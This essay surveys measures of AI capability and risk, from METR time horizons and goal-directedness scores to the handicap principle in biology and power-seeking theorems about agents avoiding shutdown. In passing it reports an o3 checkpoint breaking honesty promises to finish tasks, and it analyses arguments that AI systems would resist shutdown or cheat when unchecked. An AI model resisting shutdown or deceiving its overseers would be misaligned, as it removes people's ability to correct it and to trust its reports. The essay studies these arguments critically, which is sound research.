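Researchers who study AI capabilities have a measure with a clear definition. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long an expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. With t for the expert's time and h for the horizon, the curve is

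$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The constant β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Two models can share a horizon of 12 hours and differ in β. If β is 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, it reaches 80% only on tasks of 45 minutes or less. Someone deciding which work to hand over to a model would need to know both its horizon and β.

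Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and they estimate that it now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

Forecasters have used the trend with some success. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model had a horizon of about five hours when she made her forecast in January. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year. She guessed 24, with a range from 15 to 40, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is above the old trend and inside her range, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Another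 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, and by November it had not slowed.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In the same post, Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The benchmark had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a human. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks from only about 80 families, so the tasks are not all independent evidence.

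ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the curve up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

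Changing the tasks affected the doubling time more than any of those variations did. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the revised task set left the doubling time over the whole period almost unchanged, at 196 days, but shortened it from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023. This raised the estimated growth for those models from a factor of 4.6 per year to 6.9.

It is also unclear how much additional ability a doubling in task length represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do for heat. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. Hours are equal units, but going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may take more or less additional ability than going from 20 hours to 40. The ability needed for a doubling could also differ for other kinds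 of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

Extending the trend line treats the horizon as its own state variable, as if its next value depended only on its present one. A single rising curve can't refute that assumption, because it passes each value only once. Comparing several companies is a better test, because their models can pass the same value at different dates. As nostalgebraist observed, progress on OpenAI's models sped up well before progress on Anthropic's. If the two companies' models were similarly capable between the two speedups, capability alone did not determine how fast they improved, and a forecaster would also need variables for training methods and computation.

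The horizon estimates how long a task a model can finish. For arguments about catastrophe, it omits something more basic, which is how the model would act if it expected no check. Two models with the same horizon could do the same honest work in tests, even though one of them would cheat in that situation.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents with goals, so testing it requires knowing when a system has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

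For a single choice between two actions, let U(a) be the value of action a for the supposed goal. The observer predicts each action with a probability π proportional to e^{cU(a)}, where a larger c means more reliable pursuit of the goal. The score uses the value of c that best fits the behaviour:

$$\text{score}=\max_c\ \mathrm{E}[\ln \pi_c(a)]+\ln 2$$

Suppose the goal favours going left, and the system goes left nine times in ten. The best-fitting prediction also gives left a probability of 0.9, and the score is 0.37. A system that chose at random would score 0, and one that always went left would score the maximum, 0.69.

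A program that contains only the instruction "go left" would also score 0.69. To tell a habit from a goal, researchers must vary the surroundings so that the two lead to different actions, and the score then depends on which variations they try. It also depends on which goals they consider, since almost any fixed behaviour is optimal for some goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small gridworld, a simulated grid that an agent moves around, and found that the score fell as they made the agent's behaviour more random. This is a reasonable check of the measure, but it doesn't predict which systems will acquire goals.

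In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) gave models an explicit goal and tested how fully they used their abilities to reach it. They measured a model's skill at the parts of a task, calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used that skill fully, and compared this with its actual performance. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Unlike the time horizon, this measure separates effort from ability. But the goal comes from the prompt, whereas the worrying goals in risk arguments are ones nobody assigned.

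Neither measure is dynamically sufficient, because nobody has a rule for predicting a model's score after more training from its present score. Two systems can also have equal scores for different goals, and their behaviour will diverge when those goals conflict.

### The local learning coefficient

A third candidate, from *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), describes a policy by two numbers and comes with a theory of how training changes them. The policy's regret, G, is the difference between the best achievable average reward and its own. Its local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity and depends on how precisely training must set the network's parameters to produce that policy.

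Suppose a policy has a single parameter w and performs best at w = 0. If regret grows as w², the range of w with regret below a small ε has a width proportional to ε^{1/2}, and λ is 1/2. If regret grows as w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^{1/4}, and λ is 1/4. The second policy tolerates larger errors in w, so it counts as simpler. Real networks have too many parameters for this calculation, so researchers estimate λ by randomly disturbing the trained parameters and recording how much worse the policy gets.

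The theory describes an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all possible parameters and updates it as experience accumulates. After n episodes, up to smaller terms, it favours the region of parameters with the lowest value of

$$F=nG+\lambda\ln n$$

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.2 and a λ of 2, while a complex one has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 20. After 100 episodes, F is 29 for the simple policy and 102 for the complex one, so the learner prefers the simple policy. The preference switches at about 1,290 episodes, and by 10,000 episodes F is 2,018 for the simple policy and 1,184 for the complex one. Learning should therefore proceed in stages, with regret dropping suddenly as complexity jumps.

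Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts one set of parameters at a time, so the prediction could have failed there. Elliott and colleagues tested it with an agent that had to find cheese in a gridworld. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each transition, and the estimate of λ rose sharply.

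This is a better empirical result than the close fits of the Price equation, because the definitions of regret and λ don't force one to fall as the other rises. But it comes from one small environment, and it covers the order of the stages, not when they occur. The two numbers also don't identify a policy. If the cheese appeared equally often in both upper corners, a policy that headed for the left corner would have the same regret and λ as its mirror image, but would do much better if the cheese later appeared only on the left. A forecaster would have to know which policies were available as well as the regret and λ of each.

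### Circuits as units of selection

Other researchers look for the relevant quantities inside the neural network. A circuit is a group of connected parts of the network that together carry out a computation. One could treat circuits as the units of selection and training as the environment. Useful circuits would grow stronger and others would disappear, and some might even prevent training from changing them.

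*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) started from this picture and then changed focus. The essay argues that the picture assumes definitions of a circuit and its environment, although exactly how to define them is the confusing part and the picture's predictions change greatly with the definitions.

The two-gene example has the same difficulty. The combination AB has a fitness of 1.2 in all three populations, but the fitness of A alone is an average over its partners, so it is 1.1 in the first population, 1.2 in the second and 1 in the third. A theorist who took A as the unit might conclude that the environment had changed, when only A's partners had changed.

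In a network, the choice of units could affect a prediction about safety. Suppose one circuit does arithmetic, another copies hints, and both use the same component to read the question. Developers then train the model to stop copying hints. If whole circuits are the units, the hint circuit should disappear. If components are the units, the shared component survives because arithmetic needs it, and a little further training might quickly rebuild the rest of the hint circuit.

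CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests first finding the parts that training selects together, then defining circuits from those. Mendel did something similar when he inferred separate units of heredity from the proportions of purple and white flowers, decades before anyone knew what the units were made of. Nobody has yet found an equally clear pattern for circuits.

Researchers disagree even about which parts make up a circuit. Many use features found by a sparse autoencoder, as Soubki and colleagues did. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network's individual neurons are sparse, predictable units of computation that people can describe concisely. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) adds that neurons in an older image model looked incoherent partly because of its architecture. After ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons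 in its last layer were easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. If neurons are the better unit, Soubki and colleagues' 15 features would be poor traits to track, even though the Price equation would describe them equally well.

A convincing description of a part may still be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several of these methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. Their title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. In the simplest test, a researcher applies the same method to an untrained network and discards any finding that also appears there.

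### Hanson and Yudkowsky on untested abstractions

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how far to trust concepts invented for future AI. As MinibearRex (2012) summarizes it, Hanson advised people to avoid new abstractions that apply only to distant things and to check first that an abstraction is useful on things nearby. He pointed to economists' models of growth, which thousands of specialists had tested and refined over decades. He accepted that every usable model omits most of the world, and he wanted to know which omissions would mislead people most. Hanson repeated the advice in *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

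In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky replied that those specialists' experience was entirely about humans. He doubted that they had considered what happens when basic assumptions fail, and asked which parts of their models were supported by evidence. In his view, economic models left out an AI's ability to enlarge its own brain and redesign itself. Hanson answered that economists already had detailed models of how products improve, and that parts of an AI's mind could be such products. Their disagreement was about how easily anyone could improve those parts.

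Yudkowsky thought that reasoning about a new case could still be tested. In *Whence your abstractions*, he advises asking where an abstraction comes from. For example, people know not to hold up a hammer in a lightning storm, even if nobody they know has tried it, because they already have the category of objects that conduct electricity. His other tests include whether an argument still makes sense when shortened to a slogan and whether several independent lines of reasoning lead to its conclusion.

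Blending inheritance is a hard case for both men because it was short enough to fit on a T-shirt and matched the countless children naturalists had seen who looked like a mixture of their parents. It failed when Mendel made a cross for which blending and his own rule predicted different flowers. So Hanson's nearby cases are most useful when rival abstractions make different predictions about them, and many cases with matching predictions add little.

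Yudkowsky's worry about human experience applies to the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long people need for it. A task that takes a person ten hours may be easier for a model than one that takes ten minutes. METR's note of March 2026 lists separate difficulties for models among the refinements METR had not yet explored thoroughly. Researchers can follow Hanson's advice without waiting for a more powerful AI by checking whether human time still predicts success on kinds of tasks outside the original set.

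### Terms with and without a usable measure

Within a training run, the change in an output's probability measures its fitness exactly. Researchers can also count visible behaviours such as flattery, and the contrastive method gives a usable measure of reward-seeking on tasks like those Højmark and colleagues chose. The time horizon measures capability well enough to rank models on checkable software tasks when their scores are far apart, and to follow a trend.

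Hendrycks's argument depends on the fitness of whole AI systems, which can be measured in several ways that may rank the same systems differently. Suppose one model has ten million users and no successors, while another has ten thousand users and supplies training data for five later models. The first is fitter if fitness means copies in use, and the second if it means descendants. Harris avoids the choice by counting computing resources. This works in his equations, but measuring it in practice would require companies to disclose how they allocate those resources.

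Hendrycks's term "selfish" has the same problem. It refers to an agent spreading its own information, so an observer would first have to decide whether that information is the model's parameters, its code or a habit that other developers copy. Goal-directedness can be measured for a goal someone has already specified, but there is no measure for discovering an unknown goal in a large model. Power has a formal definition, but the amount of power it assigns depends on which goals one averages over.

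There is no agreed scale for measuring loss of control. Testers can count how often a system ignores an instruction to stop, but nobody knows how many such refusals, by which systems and with what access, would leave people unable to regain control.

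## How long repeated correction took: the handicap principle

Researchers can agree on what to measure and still misread a model. Biologists who study animal signals usually measure how a signal helps or harms survival and reproduction, yet they have argued for fifty years about the handicap principle, one explanation of why signals are honest. The first models counted against it. A later model seemed to prove it, and almost three decades passed before critics argued in full that this model had proved something else.

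### Zahavi's argument and the first models

A peacock's train attracts peahens but looks like a burden when a predator attacks. Darwin thought such ornaments spread because the matings they bring outweigh the harm. Fisher added that a preference for them can reinforce itself, since females who choose ornamented males have ornamented sons, whom other females choose. In *Mate Selection* (1975), Zahavi proposed that the harm itself makes the ornament useful. Any male would gain by looking fitter than he is, but a male who has survived with a heavy ornament has passed a test of fitness, so females can trust the ornament. The claim that signals are reliable because they handicap the signaller became known as the handicap principle.

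A small example illustrates both the appeal of the argument and the trouble with it. Suppose half of all young males are of high quality, and males survive at these rates:

| | High-quality males | Low-quality males | High-quality share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ornament | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| With the ornament | 60% | 20% | 75% |

A female who picks an ornamented survivor is more likely to get a high-quality mate. But John Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that her offspring may inherit the ornament too, and that no one could tell by verbal argument alone whether the gain outweighs the loss. If offspring take after their father, 50% of an ornamented male's sons survive, against 71% of a plain male's. Maynard Smith also modelled a version in which only sons grow the ornament. In that version of the example, 75% of an ornamented male's daughters survive, against 71% of a plain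 male's, which doesn't make up for the loss among sons.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, review three early models, including Maynard Smith's, none of which supported Zahavi's principle. Sons that inherited an ornament could make up for their lower survival if enough females preferred it, but that is Fisher's process, which works even when an ornament is unrelated to a male's quality.

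Most theorists concluded that Zahavi's logic was flawed. Richard Dawkins later wrote, more carefully, that Maynard Smith had failed to find a model in which the idea worked and had left open the possibility that somebody else would find one (quoted in Khan 2008, *Math convinces Dawkins*).

### A different hypothesis under the same name

Zahavi replied in 1977 with a two-page letter arguing that his critics had assumed too simple a kind of ornament. Males might adjust their ornaments to their condition, and an ornament of a given size might handicap a strong male less than a weak one. Under this proposal, weak males survive by not growing a large ornament, so the ornament no longer works by killing them off.

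Penn and Számadó consider this a separate hypothesis, and a sound one. But Zahavi offered it in defence of his original idea, and other biologists used the word "handicap" for both. Partly as a result, modellers in the 1980s reached conflicting conclusions. Mark Kirkpatrick concluded that the handicap mechanism does not work, even when males adjust their ornaments. Andrew Pomiankowski concluded that it sometimes does, for example when the effects of quality and the ornament on survival do not simply multiply. The table above has this feature. If the ornament instead cut every male's survival by the same proportion, 57% of the survivors would be of high quality with or without it, so surviving with an ornament would be no extra evidence of quality.

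By then, Magnus Enquist had already published a counterexample to the general claim. In his 1985 model, animals announce before a contest whether they are strong or weak, using signals that cost nothing to produce. A weak animal that claims to be strong can scare off other weak ones, but it risks a fight with a strong one. If that risk outweighs the gain, the animals signal honestly.

### Grafen's theorem

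Grafen (1990), in *Biological signals as handicaps*, used game theory to find an evolutionarily stable outcome, one in which no male or female could do better by behaving differently. He assumed that males know their own quality and choose how much to advertise, that females see only the advertising, and that the same advertising costs a worse male more. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, re-examine the example he used. A male of quality q, between 0 and 1, advertises at level a, and females judge his quality to be p. His fitness is

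$$w=p^{\,r}q^{\,a}$$

The first factor is his mating success, where r is a constant, and the second is his chance of survival. A male does best where the slope of ln w with respect to a is zero, so that rp′(a)/p = −ln q. If females judge correctly, p equals q at the level A(q) that a male of quality q chooses, and p′(a) is 1/A′(q). Therefore

$$A'(q)=\frac{r}{-q\ln q}$$

Since ln q is negative, the right-hand side is positive, and better males advertise more. With r = 3, a male of quality 0.8 advertises 4.24 units more than a male of quality 0.4. If the weaker male matched the stronger male's advertising, his mating success would rise eightfold, but his chance of survival would fall to about a fiftieth of what it was, so he does better to advertise honestly.

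This equation determines how steeply advertising rises with quality, but not the level from which it rises. Penn and Számadó point out that Grafen set that level by also assuming that the worst male's signal has no effect on his survival. Every better male's signal must then reduce his survival. The assumption may be realistic, but the signals' honesty does not depend on it. If the smallest display a male could make improved his survival, the whole curve would start lower, and the weaker male would still lose by copying the stronger one.

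Grafen nevertheless concluded that signalling "necessarily incurs waste" and that Zahavi's major claims were "thus vindicated". Zahavi's best-known critics agreed. Maynard Smith apologised to him publicly at a Royal Society meeting, and Dawkins revised *The Selfish Gene*. The handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

Grafen's models also left Maynard Smith's original objection unanswered. A companion paper included genes, but a male's quality in that model came from his environment, so females who chose well did not get better genes for their offspring. Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson later studied what happens when male advertising reduces females' fitness as well as males', and found an honest outcome only when it did not reduce the females' fitness.

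### The cost of honesty and the cost of cheating

To see the mistake in numbers, suppose that any male who signals gains a benefit of 5, as long as females respond. The first row below is the kind of case Zahavi and Grafen had in mind.

| Cost to a low-quality male | Cost to a high-quality male | Who gains by signalling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | High-quality males only |
| 7 | 0 | High-quality males only |
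| 7 | −1 | High-quality males only |
| 3 | 3 | Both |

In the first row, a low-quality male would lose 2 overall by signalling and a high-quality male gains 2, so only the high-quality male signals. In the second row, the high-quality male gives up nothing to signal and the signal is still honest, so honesty does not require waste. In the third row, the signal directly benefits him and is just as honest. In the last row, high-quality males give up as much as in the first, but everyone signals and females learn nothing. A sacrifice by honest males is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. The important number is the 7 that a low-quality male would have to give up to signal, which no male gives up as long as the signal stays honest.

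From 1995 on, several theorists derived this result in more general models. Thomas Getty went further and showed that a signal need not even reduce survival more for males in worse condition. Suppose a signal doubles mating success and lowers any male's chance of survival by 25 percentage points. For a male who would otherwise survive 80% of the time, the product of survival and mating success rises from 0.80 to 1.10. For one who would survive 40% of the time, it falls from 0.40 to 0.30. Getty argued in 2006 that ornaments are efficient investments that benefit males in good condition more, and that biologists should abandon the handicap principle.

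Grafen had proved that a stable honest outcome exists, but not that a population would reach it. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated a simple signalling game and found that evolution seldom led to handicap signalling and much more often led to partly honest signals.

The criticism was slow to spread. Clifton, Braun and Abrams (2015), in *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments*, used the principle as a premise to explain why ornament sizes in some species cluster around two values. Számadó and Penn (2017), in *Does the handicap principle explain the evolution of dimorphic ornaments?*, disputed that explanation. In their full review two years later, Penn and Számadó argued that even Grafen's critics, who had called his model too narrow, had not noticed that it was a model of Zahavi's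 1977 proposal rather than of the handicap principle.

Penn and Számadó attribute the misreading partly to the prestige of the people who endorsed it and partly to a logical error. Readers took Grafen's model for a handicap model because both explain honesty and include costs. Economists could have helped, since Michael Spence had published a nearly identical model in the 1970s. In his model, education signals ability because it is harder for less able people to acquire, and he never proposed that honest signals must be wasteful. Grafen discussed the economists' work but thought that biologists and economists could learn little from each other's models.

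### What can be said for the principle

The best defence is that Zahavi had the right idea in mind. He later wrote that a reliable signal costs a cheater more than an honest individual, which is true of the first three rows in the table. *How online misinformation works* (2025) credits him and Grafen with the idea that the costs of deceptive signals keep communicators truthful. Grafen did vindicate the handicap principle if it is defined this way.

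Grafen's word "waste" makes some sense, because in the first row of the table an honest male spends 3 on information that would be free if females could see his quality directly. But Zahavi also insisted that the waste itself makes a signal reliable, and proposed a special kind of selection that favours waste. Neither Grafen's equation nor the table supports either claim. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, also prefer to treat costly signals as investments. In their model, survival and mating success multiply, so selection favours a rough balance between them, and better males end up with larger signals.

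The dispute matters because the broad and narrow versions led researchers to measure different things. Most field studies measured how much energy a signal uses, or how much it reduces survival, in the animals that normally give it, which corresponds to the 3 in the table. To measure the 7, a researcher would have to make low-quality animals give the signal of high-quality ones.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, avoided this difficulty by setting the costs themselves. They had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which each sender had a hidden type, high or low, and chose one of two signals. A receiver then decided whether to give the sender a 1,200-forint prize. Senders of both types wanted the prize, but receivers earned money only by giving it to high types and refusing it to low ones. The researchers varied what high types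 paid for the "high" signal and, separately, how much more that signal cost than the other signal.

| What the researchers varied | Condition | Honest signals |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the high signal for high types | They received 100 forints | 59% |
| | Free | 57% |
| | They paid 100 forints | 60% |
| Extra cost of the high signal over the low one | None for either type | 49% |
| | 1,500 forints for both types | 56% |
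| | 1,500 for low types, 200 for high types | 71% |

The price that high types paid had no significant effect, while the difference in extra cost between the types had a large one. This agrees with the later models and not with the handicap principle. The test of price was weak, however, because 100 forints is small compared with a prize of 1,200. The subjects were also students who could read the costs on a screen, which is very different from how animals signal. Decisive evidence from animals is still lacking, and Penn and Számadó report no unequivocal support for either the handicap principle or Grafen's model. The strongest corrections to the principle came from derivations.

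### Which delays faster proofs would shorten

Grafen's theorem came fifteen years after Zahavi's paper, and Penn and Számadó's review came twenty-nine years after that. The answer was still useful despite the delay because peacocks were much the same in 2019 as in 1975, but AI systems change within months. At the current rate, METR's time horizon would double ten times in three years. Formal work on AI risk has often taken about that long. Cowen asked for a model of Hendrycks's argument in April 2023, and a model with something close to his first suggested assumption appeared in 2026. The work on reward-seeking was much faster, going from a toy model to an experiment within months.

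AI systems can now prove hard theorems, which makes derivation far easier. They would have no difficulty deriving Grafen's equation, which takes only a few lines of calculus.

Searching for counterexamples also takes little work once someone has stated a claim precisely. One such claim is that honest signals must cost the honest signaller something. With a benefit of 5 and whole-number costs from 0 to 7 for each of the two types, there are 64 cases to check. The signal is honest in ten, and two of those are counterexamples because the honest male's cost is zero.

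But slow derivation accounts for less than half of the delay in this case. Enquist's free signals were in print by 1985 and the general results began to appear in 1995, so most of the following quarter-century went into getting biologists to notice and interpret what theorists had already derived. A computer-checked proof might have helped a little, because it would have made every assumption explicit, including the one about the worst male. Someone could then have dropped that assumption and seen that the signals stayed honest. The checker would not have tested Grafen's claim that his theorem vindicated Zahavi, since that claim is about what Zahavi meant. Certifying the theorem might even have made readers trust the misreading more.

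AI systems could also compare a paper's conclusions with its equations, and might have caught this mistake. However, training a system on the biology textbooks of 2010 would have exposed it to many statements that Grafen proved the handicap principle. Making models easier to derive could even leave biologists with more to interpret. Kirkpatrick and Pomiankowski reached opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about how ornaments, costs and genes combine. With a hundred such models instead of two, biologists would still have had to find out which assumptions hold for real birds.

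How long correction takes depends on evidence, which a faster proof does not supply. Werren tested Hamilton's sex-ratio formula on wasps thirteen years after Hamilton published it, and the students in Budapest played their games over a year.

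## Formal corrections to AI risk arguments made without data

Researchers have corrected two arguments about AI mainly by derivation, as they did with the handicap principle. The two are the argument from instrumental convergence, which gives a reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown, and the off-switch game, which gives a reason to expect a well-designed system to accept it.

### Bostrom's thesis and a definition of power

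Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued informally that agents with very different goals would want many of the same things. As Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Bostrom's list contains self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would calculate more of them if it survived and had more computers.

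Gallow points out that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that power would be useful to most agents with the claim that most agents would therefore pursue it. The inference is doubtful, because pursuing power may require an agent to give up something it values more. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that even the claim about usefulness requires an account of what it means to promote a goal.

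Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the thesis into mathematics. They model an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that collects the greatest possible total reward, where a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its value and γ is between 0 and 1. Let V*(s) be this greatest total, starting from state s. The power of the state is

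$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{E}\big[V^*(s)-R(s)\big]$$

where the average E covers many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in state s and cannot affect that reward. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there, its current state has a power of n/(n + 1), the average of the largest of n such numbers. With two options the power is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4.

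### Counting reward functions

The agent can now either shut down, which leads to one terminal state, or stay on and settle permanently in any of three others. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4.

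Turner and colleagues prove their theorems without assuming that rewards are independent and random. They start from any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. For example, a reward function might give 10 to shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 to the other end states. These four rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, which is again 3/4. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" when they write that most reward functions favour keeping options open.

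This answered one objection to the verbal thesis, which was that it projects a human wish to live onto machines. The count does not include any fear of death, and survival ranks higher only because it leaves more options open.

The count also applies to the other three end states as much as to shutdown, because each has the same 1/4 chance of being best. Turner and colleagues note that by this reasoning, a robot would tend not to idle forever in any particular spot in a room. Shutdown differs from a spot in a room because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that doesn't want to end up there has to avoid entering it.

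Optimal agents do not always hold on to power either. Suppose the agent can also stay at the fork permanently, but cannot leave the other three end states once it enters them. Without shutdown, a patient agent at the fork can choose among four lasting states, so the fork has a power of about 4/5. Each of the other three end states has a power of 1/2. Yet for three quarters of reward functions, the agent does best to give up its options and settle in one of those three. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

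### Shutdown as five states

The figure of 3/4 depends on counting shutdown as one state. Suppose the modeller also records where the machine ends up after shutdown, and the agent can choose among five storerooms. The machine works as before, but the model now has eight end states, and only three require staying on. The probability that staying on is best falls to 3/8, so shutdown is best under most reward functions.

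Thorstad makes this objection with what he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept that conclusion, we can solve the problem of shutdown easily by giving AIs a Dreamland. One could reply that an intelligent agent would value all the dreams about equally, but this reply gives up the counting of states that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

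One defence is that an agent may also be able to shut down later. Staying on then keeps all eight end states available, so a patient agent never loses by staying on, however many storerooms there are. This restores some of the tendency to stay on. But for five eighths of reward functions the best end state is still a storeroom, and an agent with such a reward function has no reason to resist a shutdown order that lets it choose the room.

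A modeller could also count two states as different only when the agent cares about the difference. An agent that doesn't care which storeroom it ends up in would then have one shutdown state, and the figure would return to 3/4. This rule is sensible, but it requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to require that.

### Goals that training would produce

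Real AI systems are not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one example, a rule receives a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule doesn't maximize anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable and has no tendency toward B.

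This result showed that assuming optimality was unnecessary, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers decision-makers ranging from optimal to random. But including random ones makes the word "seeking" misleading, because an agent that wants nothing and picks one of the four end states at random would also avoid shutdown three times in four.

Both theorems describe a share of possible settings, but developers do not choose settings at random. Turner and colleagues conceded in the original paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that this may be hard. Turner later called it unrealistic to assume that designers who might specify one reward function might equally specify any rearrangement of it. Turner also warned against treating a reward function as a description of the trained system's goal, since the system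 may pursue something other than reward. A theorem about agents that maximize reward would not apply to such a system.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 make some crime the best choice. This is the same 3/4 as at the fork, but it does not mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share without making him more dangerous. The count is informative only if his upbringing could easily have given him the rearranged values.

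Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about an AI's designers, and that they treat the AI as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't.

His reasons for optimism are weaker than his criticism. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence instructed to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's account of what it would do is limited evidence of how it will act. For example, the late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested often broke its promise to be honest so that it could finish a task.

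### Random desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random. In his model, the agent has desires about whole ways the world could be, including its own actions. He proves that in a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either act. An AI whose only decision was whether to shut down or stay on would therefore be equally likely to prefer either. If staying on leads to a further choice, the odds favour staying on, but only because of that further choice.

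He does find three biases. An agent choosing among three or more acts is more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. If its desires for the possible worlds are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an act leads to world i with probability Pᵢ, then the act's expected utility has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i P_i^2}$$

The standard deviation of an act's expected value is σ if the act has a certain result, 0.71σ if it has two equally likely results and 0.5σ if it has four. The act with a certain result is therefore the most likely of the three to be the best, at about 38% against 33% and 29% for the others, and also the most likely to be the worst. These differences don't clearly favour the items on Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests that cognitive enhancement might even leave more to chance, since an agent can't easily predict what it will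 choose after becoming smarter.

The agent is also more likely to make choices that leave it with more choices later. Suppose it is offered one prize a day for ten days and can take only one. If its desires are random, the first prize is the best with probability 1/10, so it waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

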